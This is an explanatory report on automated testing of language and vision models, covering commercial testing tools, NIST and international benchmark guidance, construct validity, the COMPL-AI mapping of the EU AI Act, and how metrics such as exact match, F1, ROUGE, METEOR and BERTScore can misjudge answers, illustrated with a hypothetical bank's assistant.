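# Automated testing of language and vision models against fixed metric suites, and what a passed suite can show

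## What automated model testing is and what its reports are used for

In automated model testing, software gives an AI model a prepared set of inputs, scores its outputs by rules people chose beforehand, compares the scores with pass/fail limits, and writes a report. People use the report to pick a model, release it or send it back for repair. The method covers language models, which take in and produce text, and vision models, which take in images.

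A hypothetical bank wants to deploy a customer-service assistant, a language model that looks up the bank's documents to answer questions about cards, fees and payments. It also wants a vision model that reads loan applicants' phone photos of their payslips and copies the name, date and net pay into a form. Both models do well in a demonstration, but it covers only perhaps twenty questions and a handful of clean photographs. Once deployed, the assistant could give thousands of customers a wrong answer about fees, and one digit misread by the vision model could decide a loan.

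### The parts of a testing tool

Every such tool needs test items, each of which is one input to the model, usually with a reference answer or scoring rule. It also needs a connection to the system under test, which may be a model alone or a model together with its prompts, filters, data sources and tools. Scorers apply the metrics, which are the rules that turn outputs into numbers, and a threshold score separates a pass from a fail. The report lists the scores, the verdicts and, in a good tool, the individual outputs behind them. If the bank chooses its items and metrics before testing and does not change them in response to what the model does, it has a fixed suite.

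Suppose one item asks the assistant how long a customer has to dispute a card payment. The reference answer is 120 days, taken from the bank's current terms. The tool sends the question through the same interface that the bank's app uses. The assistant looks up a document and replies that the customer has 90 days. A simple scorer searches the reply for the reference figure, does not find it and records a 0. The suite has 200 items on disputes, and the assistant gets 188 right, or 94%. The bank's threshold is 95%, so the report shows a fail. An engineer opens the twelve wrong answers, sees that in nine of them the assistant had retrieved last year's terms, and removes the old file. A payslip test follows the same steps, with a photograph of the payslip in place of the question and the printed net pay as the reference answer.

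Terms vary between tools. *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems*, which describes Giskard's open-source testing library, calls the system under test the "target", an input with its rules a "scenario", each rule a "check" and a collection of scenarios a "suite". In its introductory example, the target is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris". A second language model then checks whether a short passage about France supports that answer, so even this simple test depends on another model's judgment. Checks like this are useful because one question can have several valid replies, and the bank's simple scorer would mark "about four months" wrong.

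### How test sets became products

Test sets are much older than these tools. A model can memorise the examples it learned from, so machine-learning researchers began to train it on one part of their data and count its errors on a part they had held out. At first, researchers used each held-out set for one project. Later they began to publish these sets as benchmarks, so that others could score different models on the same items. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s, came with 10,000 test images that researchers across the field reused. The organisers of the ImageNet challenge, a yearly object-recognition contest that began in 2010, kept the test labels private and scored the entries themselves. GLUE, from 2018, combined results on nine language tasks into one overall score.

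Publishing benchmarks made results comparable. However, a public benchmark is built from whatever data its makers could collect, so it may be less similar to what the bank's model will process than a held-out set of the bank's own payslips.

Companies also sell tools that reduce the work of using benchmarks. When AWS (2023), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, added language-model evaluation to SageMaker Clarify, it told customers that they were spending days finding relevant benchmarks, setting up tools and running each model, often to get results that were hard to interpret. It said the new feature would compare models on accuracy, robustness, bias and toxicity in minutes. On its machine-learning blog, AWS added that academic tools required specialist knowledge and that customers had to repeat the tedious work for each new or retrained model. A few months later, VentureBeat covered the launch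 of a platform from Kolena, a San Francisco start-up. Customers connected a model and supplied their own dataset and a list of requirements, and the platform reran the tests whenever the model changed.

### The products in late 2026

The available products range from free code libraries to platforms that keep a register of every AI system in a company. The account below is based on their makers' own descriptions, which are good evidence of what a product offers but not of how well it finds faults.

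Giskard is mainly a testing library. Version 3 tests language-model applications and agents, which are models that take actions through other software, and it can also wrap other kinds of model. It no longer includes the automatic scan for performance, bias and robustness problems in models of tabular data, and Giskard has no plans to restore it. A paid edition, the Hub, adds shared workspaces, scheduled evaluations and alerts. Giskard's *AI Agent Evaluation and Red Teaming Platform* warns that scan results "are not a safety or compliance guarantee."

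Deepchecks sells a platform that compares versions of a language-model application, scores their outputs automatically and monitors them in production (Deepchecks, *Evaluate AI Progress with Know Your Agent*). In May 2026 the security company Check Point agreed to acquire the Deepchecks team and intellectual property to speed up work on its own network-security product, but made no promise about the testing platform in its announcement (Check Point, 2026). Deepchecks was still offering the platform in August, but its future is unclear, which matters to buyers considering a multi-year contract, such as a bank.

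Resaro, with headquarters in Singapore and Europe, covers both of the bank's models. Its *AI Testing and Continuous Validation* describes a library of metrics for systems ranging from language models to object detection, with thresholds set by the customer. *AI Test Modules* also covers face recognition, deepfake detectors and the perception systems of autonomous machines. Resaro can also run the tests itself. The customer provides a description of the use, access to the system and some seed data, and Resaro returns findings across five kinds of risk, with suggested fixes.

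Citadel Lens, made by the Tokyo start-up Citadel AI, tests language, vision and tabular models, according to OECD's *Citadel Lens*, a catalogue entry that the OECD does not vet. For image models, Citadel AI (2024) listed tests of noise tolerance and fairness, a search for regions of the data that the model has not learned, and estimates of which labels are wrong. By October 2025, the company was presenting Lens as a tool for governance as well as testing.

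Holistic AI and LatticeFlow AI approach testing through governance. Holistic AI's platform, described in *An End-to-End AI Governance Platform*, combines an inventory of a company's AI systems with automated tests and compliance paperwork. The company lists tests for language models, agents, classic machine learning and vision. In July 2026 LatticeFlow AI (2026) launched a single platform with a public registry that links more than 40 governance frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, to ready-made evaluations. Both companies also sell red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail, so their products now go well beyond fixed suites.

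Cloud providers build evaluators into the services where customers already run their models. According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, SageMaker Clarify closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, less than three years after it gained language-model evaluation. Existing customers keep access, and the underlying fmeval library still works by itself. Amazon Bedrock Evaluations is the managed replacement for testing language models. Microsoft offers evaluators in its Foundry service for coherence, relevance and groundedness (whether the retrieved documents support an answer). Some were still in public preview when Microsoft published its reference list, and Microsoft advises against using preview features for production work.

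Because these tools change so much, a product name in a report gives little information about which tests were run. "Tested with Giskard" could mean two quite different sets of tests, depending on the version.

### What gets tested, and when

The bank could test its assistant at two stages. Before building anything, it can send the same questions to three bare models and pick the best. Once it has written the instructions, connected the documents and added filters, it can test the whole system. Passing the first test does not guarantee passing the second. In a trial on an anti-money-laundering assistant, Resaro found that the same language model could pass or fail tests for hallucination (producing false or unsupported statements) depending on the structure of the prompt and the context around it. This is to be expected, since the instructions and documents are part of the model's input.

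NTT DATA's *Ensuring AI Safety* gives a fuller example. The Japanese IT company ran Citadel's Lens for LLMs, the language-model version of Lens, on an in-house question-answering system that its staff were already using. The test items came from a public dataset of malicious prompts in Japanese, prompts that the testers wrote for this use, and logs of real questions. The tool gave each answer a toxicity score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) and a consistency score for how well it matched the documents the system had retrieved. When asked about condolence leave, the system replied that it had no information. That answer got a consistency score of 0, and the testers found that the retrieved document did contain the rules. Testing the language model alone could not have revealed this fault, because the model would not have been given the leave rules.

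For another test item, the system correctly explained how to change the password for a company site, but the tool gave its answer a toxicity score of 1, the worst possible. NTT DATA judged the answer proper for an in-house system, though perhaps undesirable in a public chatbot. The same answer with the same score can therefore be acceptable in one deployment and doubtful in another, so readers can't judge it by the score alone. The testers did not mind the false alarm, since the tool had missed no risk. It would matter more to a bank that blocks releases automatically. The article's four cases show that both useful catches and false alarms occur, but they are far too few to show how often.

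Tests also differ in when they run. Citadel AI separates automated tests during development, which end in an evaluation report, from automated monitoring of a live model, which can lead to retraining. Microsoft treats the test just before release as a final quality check. In its account of Foundry, it also recommends using the same evaluator definitions during development, at every code change and on live traffic, so that results stay comparable. The results are still only partly comparable, because real customers ask about things the suite does not cover, and their questions come without reference answers, so metrics that need one cannot be used. If the bank changes its dispute period in January, the old suite will keep marking "120 days" as correct until someone edits it, while complaints in the live logs may reveal the problem within a day.

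Some monitoring products also intervene in how a system runs. Holistic AI sells one set of software agents that watch outputs and raise alerts, and another that restricts which tools a system may call or how much it may spend. Once the bank turns on such a control, that control becomes part of the system under test, so earlier results apply to a different system.

### Who reads the report

Engineers read the report to decide what to fix and whether to accept a change. For the bank's engineer, the twelve wrong answers matter more than the 94% score. Resaro advertises a pass or fail result on every pull request (a proposed code change), with the data behind each failure.

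A buyer wants to know which product to choose, or whether a supplier's system is good enough to pay for, and so needs competing systems to be tested on the same items under the same conditions. The risk officer decides whether the bank can accept the remaining faults, and on what terms. For example, the bank might let the assistant answer questions about fees but require it to pass disputes to a person. Citadel AI's *AIセーフティ強化に関する研究開発プロジェクト速報* (2025), a set of slides on an AI safety research project, also divides the company's reports by reader, with technical reports for the people who build and run a system and governance reports for risk management, compliance and internal audit.

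Auditors come last and check whether the evidence supports the bank's claims. They need to be able to trace the verdict back to the threshold, the test and the data. Some auditors work for outside bodies. Citadel AI says that BSI, the British standards organisation, uses its tool in technical reviews of high-risk AI. In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit independent testers, and Resaro now holds an accreditation under it. The AI Verify Foundation describes the programme as the first of its kind in Asia.

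These readers often see different documents from a single run, and the later documents contain less detail. Where the engineer's report shows 200 questions about card disputes, a governance report may show only a green mark beside a clause of the AI Act. The mark adds no evidence beyond those questions, so anyone who relies on it has good reason to ask to see them.

### Why use a fixed suite

A fixed suite takes little work to repeat, because people write the items and reference answers once and software does the marking. It runs fast enough to use while an engineer is still working on a change. It is also repeatable, because different models or suppliers face the same items and rules, though a model's replies may vary somewhat from run to run. Finally, it exposes regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into something that used to work. If the bank moves to a newer model and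 its score on the dispute items falls from 188 to 171, the bank can learn about the drop before its customers notice.

Companies feel a need for automated testing. For a project commissioned by the Japanese public agency NEDO, Citadel AI interviewed 28 firms that were ahead in using generative AI. Typically, one small team handled AI governance for the whole company, could not realistically do all the technical checks by hand, and did not know how much checking was enough. No existing benchmark matched a given firm's own work, and what firms wanted to measure differed so much from one use to the next that Citadel AI, which sells metrics, concluded that general-purpose ones would be hard to build. The bank can buy the software that runs the tests, but it will have to write most of the questions about its own cards, fees and payslips.

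## Deciding what the test must show and choosing the metrics

Before the bank writes its own test questions, it has to decide what it wants to learn from the answers. The same 200 questions about card disputes might help it choose between two models, or decide whether the assistant may handle disputes without a person. A suite that works for one of these decisions may work badly for the other.

Two official documents from 2026 offer guidance. In January the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff who run such tests, but it may also help people who buy AI systems based on test reports. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not seem to have published a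 final version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, from July, still cites the January draft and builds on it. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote the document for outside testers who use existing benchmarks. NIST has meanwhile moved on to other drafts. The latest, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026; SI is short for "super intelligence"), is about measuring how much a model helps people do a task.

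### From a decision to a metric

Both documents begin with the purpose of the test, then discuss benchmarks. The bank wants to decide whether the assistant may answer dispute questions by itself or must pass them to staff. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST wants testers to write down both the intended use of the result and the ability they are testing. For a launch decision, the bank needs questions about as hard as its customers' own, even if every candidate gets most of them right, whereas comparing two models would require questions hard enough to show a difference between them.

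Next, the bank defines the property it wants to test. It wants "accurate" answers, but its engineers may mean answers that match the current terms, while its complaints team may also expect each answer to mention the deadline. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe a framework from social science that separates a background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a word, from a systematised concept, which is the one definition testers adopt for their purpose. Testers need the systematised concept before they can build a test and check it. The bank might define an accurate reply as one that gives every deadline, fee and next step that the current terms attach to the customer's situation, and contradicts none of them.

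The definition should also cover how consistent the system has to be. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs argued that the draft focuses too much on capability. If an assistant is right 70% of the time, the bank can send the questions it gets wrong to staff, but only if it fails on the same questions every time. The accuracy score doesn't show whether it does, so the researchers ran each task five times to check. They want NIST to treat reliability as a separate test objective.

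The bank then lists what the test leaves out, perhaps questions in Spanish, long conversations and customers who try to trick the assistant. The International Network asks testers to acknowledge such gaps and, when an ability has several parts, to measure each part separately. To answer a dispute question, the assistant must find the right document and read it correctly. With a separate score for each step, the engineer would have quickly traced the problem to last year's terms.

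Test items should resemble what customers will ask. Smith reports that NIST wants testers to record whether a benchmark measures the property directly or is only a proxy for it. The International Network recommends reading some items by hand, then checking their difficulty, variety and number, and the risk that the model saw them in training. It also warns about saturation, where the leading models all score so high that the benchmark can no longer distinguish them. For its own suite, the bank can randomly sample last year's customer messages within each type of dispute, so that rare but costly types get enough items.

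The metric should count the errors that matter for the decision. The International Network gives the example of a hiring tool. One firm may care most about recall, the share of strong candidates that the tool finds, and another about precision, the share of the tool's picks who are strong. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are strong. One tool picks 10 people, 9 of them strong, so its precision is 90% and its recall is 45%. Another picks 40 people, 18 of them strong, so its precision is 45% and its recall is 90%. The first tool suits a firm that has time for only a few interviews, and the second suits a firm that wants to miss as few strong candidates as possible.

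The International Network warns that once testers decide to automate scoring, they tend to drift towards properties that a machine can easily score, and may end up measuring a stand-in for what they care about. Software can instantly check a reply for "120 days", but it has more trouble judging whether a worried customer would know what to do after reading it, which may matter more. According to Smith, NIST's draft likewise finds that automated benchmarks work best for structured, checkable tasks that stay stable over time, and less well where the judgment is subjective or a person is part of the process. The network recommends treating automation as a decision in its own right and comparing the automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample.

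Finally, the bank decides what score would change its decision to launch, since it doesn't need the test if no score would. The network's document does not cover how to interpret results, although it suggests baselines such as human performance, which are needed to tell whether a score of 10% is good or bad. The bank can set its minimum score by considering the consequences of wrong answers. Suppose the assistant will get 10,000 dispute questions a year, and the complaints team can find and correct about 500 wrong answers. Then the assistant must score at least 95% to work alone, before any allowance for the margin of error in a test of 200 items. The bank should fix this number before it sees any results, because 94% will look more acceptable once a launch date depends on it.

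### Construct validity

A bank that has followed all these steps may still have a test that measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property its users take it to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to measure things they could not observe directly, such as personality. In a list of open problems in AI measurement, NIST notes that claims about abilities such as mathematical reasoning often don't match what the benchmark measures.

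Testers can look for several kinds of evidence of validity. Content validity means that the suite covers the range of cases it is meant to test. The bank's suite would lack it if all 200 dispute items were about stolen cards and none were about goods that never arrived. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same property agree. The bank would have some evidence of it if its suite ranked five candidate models in the same order as its dispute specialists, who grade real chats.

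Discriminant validity means that the score does not simply follow some other property. If the suite accepts only answers in a strict computer-readable format, the model that is best at formatting may score highest even if it knows little about disputes. Predictive validity means that the score predicts later performance. The bank can check this after three months by seeing whether the versions with higher scores gave staff fewer wrong answers to correct.

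### What benchmark papers report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark makers deal with validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. On 50 papers that people had also labelled, the screening had an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 84%, so it probably discarded some papers that belonged in the review. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445.

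For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, the task, the metric and the claims its makers drew from the results. In GSM8K, for instance, the target is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a school word problem, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers. Their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, so the percentages are best read as approximate.

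About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Convenience sampling, which means using whatever dataset is at hand, supplied all the test items in 12% of the papers and some of them in another 27%. Only 53% gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, even counting those whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

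Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, with checklists. They want benchmark makers to define the target and its limits, control for unrelated skills such as formatting, sample items at random or by strata, and report the weaknesses of any old material they reuse. Their example of reused material is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers. The International Network's advice on definitions and exclusions repeats parts of these checklists almost word for word.

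### Testing the benchmarks themselves

The review covers what benchmark makers wrote, and a benchmark may be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (September 2026) tested validity more directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Of these, 17 covered capabilities such as reasoning and 39 covered safety concepts such as bias or refusal. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was labelled as measuring. If the labels are right, benchmarks within a group should rank the models in a similar order, and benchmarks from different groups should agree less.

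The researchers compared rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Without ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If one benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences sum to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. They excluded four saturated benchmarks and four whose results depended heavily on answer format, leaving 48.

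Scores on capability benchmarks with the same label mostly correlated with one another, but they often correlated just as well with scores on benchmarks with a different capability label, so "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores may not be measuring separate things. Among safety benchmarks, correlations within the refusal, bias and safety-detection groups were often near zero or negative. Two benchmarks labelled as bias tests can therefore rank the same models quite differently, and a report that gives "bias: pass" without naming the benchmark is of little use.

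The researchers also compared answers item by item, using a standard model from educational testing. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and puts the chance of a right answer at 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula once with a single shared ability and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, then compared how well the two versions predicted held-back answers. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than an incorrect one. Separate abilities raised AUC by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks with the same label and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. The largest increase, 0.062, was between refusal (turning down harmful requests) and over-refusal (turning down harmless ones). Benchmark makers designed over-refusal tests to catch what refusal tests miss, so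 the separate labels are justified in this case.

Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing an answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues grouped the formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of the concept disappeared. A bank that replaces its exact-match scorer with a model as judge may therefore be changing what it measures, even if it keeps every question.

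Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model. Models' rankings on that score matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

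Capability benchmarks may correlate so widely because strong models tend to do well at everything, and the analysis does not control for this general ability. Bias may also have several parts that vary independently, so weak correlation between bias benchmarks need not mean that any one of them is bad. The results did hold separately for models from before and after October 2024.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis that became public in February 2026, tries to deal with the general-ability problem. Psychologists' factor models treat test scores as noisy signs of a few hidden abilities. When researchers apply them to language models, the main "ability" they find is largely a proxy for the model's size. Computer scientists' scaling laws account for size, but the version Kearns examines ignores measurement error. Kearns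 combines the two approaches, so that size influences the hidden abilities, which produce the scores with some error.

This combined model fitted results from a public leaderboard of open models better than the factor model did after Kearns allowed for its complexity, and the factor that stood for size disappeared. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach did. The method needs results from many models on many tests, which a bank with three candidates and one suite doesn't have, so for now it is more useful for building benchmarks than for choosing them.

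### From a law's wording to a benchmark

Sometimes the property to be tested comes from a law, so the tester cannot choose its wording. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) tried to connect the requirements of the EU's AI Act to tests of language models. The team came from ETH Zurich, the Sofia research institute INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI. They grouped the requirements under the Act's six ethical principles, translated them into technical requirements for a model, and looked for benchmarks to match. The free, open-source suite had 27 benchmarks at release, according to INSAIT (2024).

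The bank's assistant falls under one of the simpler requirements. Article 50(1) obliges providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". Guldimann and colleagues turn this into a technical requirement called disclosure of AI presence, under which the model should deny being human. They test it with 74 generated scenarios containing yes/no questions, some straightforward and some deliberately misleading. The metric is the share of scenarios in which the model denies being human. That share goes into an average for the transparency principle, which goes into an overall score.

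Several steps in this chain require judgment. The Act requires that people be informed, but the test covers only what a model replies when someone asks. The bank could meet the requirement with a clear notice above the chat window, whatever the model would say. A model could also pass all 74 scenarios in a product that informs only people who ask. Guldimann and colleagues tested only the model because they had access to nothing else.

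Weighting the requirements equally in the average is another choice, made because the Act does not rank them. But the transparency principle also covers general capabilities, including coding, so a model that sometimes claims to be human can make up the lost points by writing better programs. A bank that wants to know whether a model discloses that it is an AI needs the separate score for disclosure.

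The suite has no pass mark. A model that claims to be human in one scenario out of 74 scores 98.6%, and the article does not specify whether that is enough. The difficulty is greater with Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". COMPL-AI tests robustness partly by adding spelling errors, dialect and paraphrase to exam questions and measuring how much the model's performance changes. In 2024 GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.83 on the principle that covers robustness and safety, and the much smaller Mistral-7B scored 0.40, but there was no way to determine from these scores whether either level was "appropriate". Guldimann and colleagues point out that legislators deliberately leave such words open to give judges discretion, and that this makes it hard to draw conclusions about compliance from a benchmark. They add that COMPL-AI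 is not official auditing software and that its results are not legally binding.

### Is an imperfect proxy better than no test?

COMPL-AI gives no score for corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome) or explainability, because the team found no adequate test for either, and it calls for more research. For other requirements it uses a partial substitute. The Act requires that the people who deploy a high-risk system be able to interpret its output, but no method interprets the output of large language models well, so COMPL-AI measures calibration instead, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It sorts answers into bands by confidence and computes the expected calibration error, Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. If a model is 90% confident about 100 answers and gets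 70 right, that band's gap is 20 percentage points.

Guldimann and colleagues admit that this misses parts of interpretability, but argue that it still gives a practitioner some idea of how far to trust a model's assessment of its own answers. They also argue more broadly for measuring what can be measured. Developers had concentrated on capabilities, and the suite showed which areas they had neglected, such as robustness in small models and fairness in almost all models. It also showed that some benchmarks were weak. INSAIT quotes a European Commission spokesperson who welcomed the project as "a first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements.

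This defence is persuasive as long as a model can fail the test and readers know what was tested. The privacy benchmark met neither condition very well. All twelve models got a perfect 1 for "user privacy protection" because the available test could not detect memorised personal data in any of them. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the models were safe with personal data, when the test had only failed to find a problem. COMPL-AI also uses BBQ to measure bias. The finding that BBQ's accuracy score follows reasoning is a reason for caution there, although BBQ also has a separate bias score.

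Branford and Kraft also object that once a benchmark becomes a standard, it shapes which systems companies build and which ones people trust, whatever its flaws. A poor proxy can then do more harm than an open gap, since people may at least notice the gap and try to fill it. Much of that risk comes from how a report labels the result. "When asked, the assistant denied being human in all 74 scenarios" is a claim the bank's auditor can check and a customer can understand. If the report turns it into "Article 50: compliant", the auditor will have to ask about the notice above the chat window.

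## Scoring language models with text metrics, perturbations, toxicity and bias tests

Once the bank knows what its test should show, it needs rules that turn hundreds of replies into numbers. FMEval, Amazon's open-source library for testing language models, is a good example to study because its formulas, datasets and code are public. Schwöbel, Franceschi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* that they reduced a large research literature to a few tests that people without special training could run.

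The library has outlasted SageMaker Clarify, the service that first offered it, and AWS still recommends it for testing models that run on SageMaker. In November 2026 the public Python package index offered version 1.2.3 on the page for AWS's *Foundation Model Evaluations Library*. Development seems to have slowed. Safety's *Fmeval*, which tracks the package, lists only an updated dependency and support for newer versions of Python in the two releases before 1.2.3. Bedrock Evaluations uses several of the same datasets, according to AWS's *General text generation for model evaluation in Amazon Bedrock*, so much of what follows applies there too.

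FMEval divides its tests by task, as AWS's *Using prompt datasets and available evaluation dimensions in model evaluation jobs* sets out:

| Task | Property | Built-in datasets | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended generation | Factual knowledge | T-REx | Whether the reply contains the reference answer |
| Open-ended generation | Semantic robustness | T-REx, BOLD, WikiText-2 | Word error rate |
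| Open-ended generation | Stereotyping | CrowS-Pairs | Share of pairs in which the model favours the stereotype; log-probability difference |
| Open-ended generation | Toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts, BOLD | Classifier score |
| Summarisation | Accuracy | Government Report, Gigaword | ROUGE-N, METEOR, BERTScore |
| Summarisation | Semantic robustness | Same as for accuracy | Change in the accuracy scores |
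| Summarisation | Toxicity | Same as for accuracy | Classifier score |
| Question answering | Accuracy | BoolQ, NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA | Exact match, quasi-exact match; precision, recall and F1 over words |
| Question answering | Semantic robustness | Same as for accuracy | Change in the accuracy scores |
| Question answering | Toxicity | Same as for accuracy | Classifier score |
| Classification | Accuracy | Women's E-Commerce Clothing Reviews | Accuracy, precision, recall, balanced accuracy |
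| Classification | Semantic robustness | Same as for accuracy | Change in accuracy |

The datasets are all in English and come from public sources. BoolQ contains yes/no questions that people typed into Google, T-REx contains facts from Wikipedia, and RealToxicityPrompts contains 100,000 sentence openings from the web. None of them covers card disputes, but the bank can load its own questions and reference answers and apply the same metrics. By default, most of the tests use only 100 items from a dataset.

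### Comparing an answer with a reference

Exact match scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 if it is not. Quasi-exact match cleans up both texts before comparing them. The usual method, which the search-research library PyTerrier also uses, converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation, the words "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces. "The Antarctic." then matches "Antarctic".

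Removing punctuation before comparing answers works for trivia but is dangerous for a bank. Both "$1.50" and "$150" become "150", so an assistant that overstates a fee a hundredfold gets full marks. For amounts of money, the bank needs exact match or a rule that parses numbers correctly.

Longer answers rarely match a reference word for word, so FMEval also counts shared words. After the same clean-up, precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. In a sample report from AWS's *Model evaluation results*, the reference names four influential people in technology, and the model's slightly rambling answer names two of them. Recall reflects this half-right answer more fairly, scoring it 0.47 where exact match gives it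 0.

Counting shared words can also score a false answer above a correct one. Suppose the correct answer to a medical question is "the drug is safe for children", and a model replies "the drug is not safe for children". Without the articles, the reference has five words and the reply has six, and they share five. Precision is 5/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 10/11, or about 0.91, although the reply is false. Another model's reply, "Yes, kids can take it", is correct but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

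The problem gets worse when a cutoff turns the score into a pass or a fail. Microsoft's *F1Evaluator.cs*, the source code for a similar metric, applies a default cutoff to the F1 score. Any cutoff between 0 and 0.9 would pass the false answer about the drug and fail the true one.

The bank can avoid much of this by writing its items carefully. If the question ends with "Answer yes or no" and the metric is exact match, a wrong "no" scores 0. Word matching is also fairly safe when the answer is a name or a place, as it is for most of FMEval's built-in questions, but less safe when the answer can be put in several ways. Schwöbel and colleagues give the example of a question about who lives in Tokyo's imperial palace. The reference answer is "the Imperial Family", so "the Emperor of Japan" counts as wrong.

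The prompt's instructions also have to match the form of the reference answer. One sample question in AWS's *What are foundation model evaluations?* is whether "himalaya" is the highest mountain in the world. The reference answer is "False, Mt. Everest is the highest mountain in the world", but the default template limits the answer to "True" or "False". A model that follows this instruction and correctly replies "False" scores 0 for exact match and 0.22 for F1, because its answer contains only one of the eight words left in the reference once "the" is removed.

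Word metrics catch many faults, especially when testers compare several of them. Schwöbel and colleagues ran seven anonymised models on 100 questions from each of the three question-answering datasets. Three of the models had high recall but did much worse on every other metric. The researchers read the replies and found odd answers that a person would probably have rejected. For example, a model that replied "True False" to every true-or-false question would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an exact match of 0. AWS suggests using recall for wordy models, but a tester who looked only at recall would have missed the fault. Even a metric that gives some single answers the wrong score can reveal a regression, if its average drops sharply after an update.

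The factual knowledge test has the loosest scoring rule. FMEval gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "Berlin is the capital of", and checks whether the continuation contains "Germany" anywhere. The code in AWS's *fmeval.eval_algorithms.factual_knowledge* ignores capitalisation and accepts the reference answer even inside a longer word or number. If the reference is "UK", the reply "Ukraine" scores 1, and a reference of "$5" would match a reply of "$50". The person writing the items can accept any one of several answers or require all of them, such as red, yellow and blue for a question about the primary colours.

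### Scoring summaries

The bank may also want a model to summarise complaint calls for its staff. FMEval compares each summary with one a person wrote, using three metrics that allow progressively more variation in wording.

ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's N-word sequences that also appear in the model's summary. In an example from AWS's *Accuracy*, the reference is "The dog played fetch with the ball in the park" and the summary is "The dog played with the ball". The reference has nine two-word sequences, and four of them ("the dog", "dog played", "with the", "the ball") are in the summary, so ROUGE-2 is 4/9, or 0.44. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. ROUGE can also strip word endings, so that "raining" matches "rain".

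METEOR always strips word endings and also accepts synonyms. It matches the words of the two texts and computes precision P and recall R. In its standard form, it combines them as PR / (0.9P + 0.1R), which gives recall much more weight. It then multiplies the result by 1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³, where a chunk is an unbroken run of matched words, so jumbled word order lowers the score.

Schwöbel and colleagues illustrate this with the reference "It is fall." If the full stop counts as a word, "It is autumn." matches all four words in one chunk and scores 0.99, while "It is summer." matches three words in two chunks and scores 0.64. ROUGE gives both summaries the same score.

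BERTScore uses a second, smaller language model to turn words into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings in context. In its original form, it finds the closest match in the reference for each word of the summary, measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and averages these values to get precision. For recall, it matches each word of the reference to the summary instead. BERTScore gives the autumn summary 0.98 and the summer summary 0.93. This ranks them correctly, but 0.93 looks like an excellent score even though the summer summary names the wrong season.

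None of this solves the problem of the missing or added "not". The false answer about the drug scores 1 on ROUGE-1, 0.8 on ROUGE-2 and about 0.97 on METEOR. AWS warns that BERTScore may be unreliable for short texts in which one important word has changed.

Patel, Agrawal and Kumar (2024), of the call-centre software company Observe.AI, altered summaries of calls to test existing metrics and found weaknesses in them. The bank could run a small version of this test by taking 50 good summaries, changing one date, amount or "not" in each, and seeing how far the score falls. If the score hardly changes, the metric offers little protection against that kind of error. Such weaknesses are one reason many tools now use a language model as the grader.

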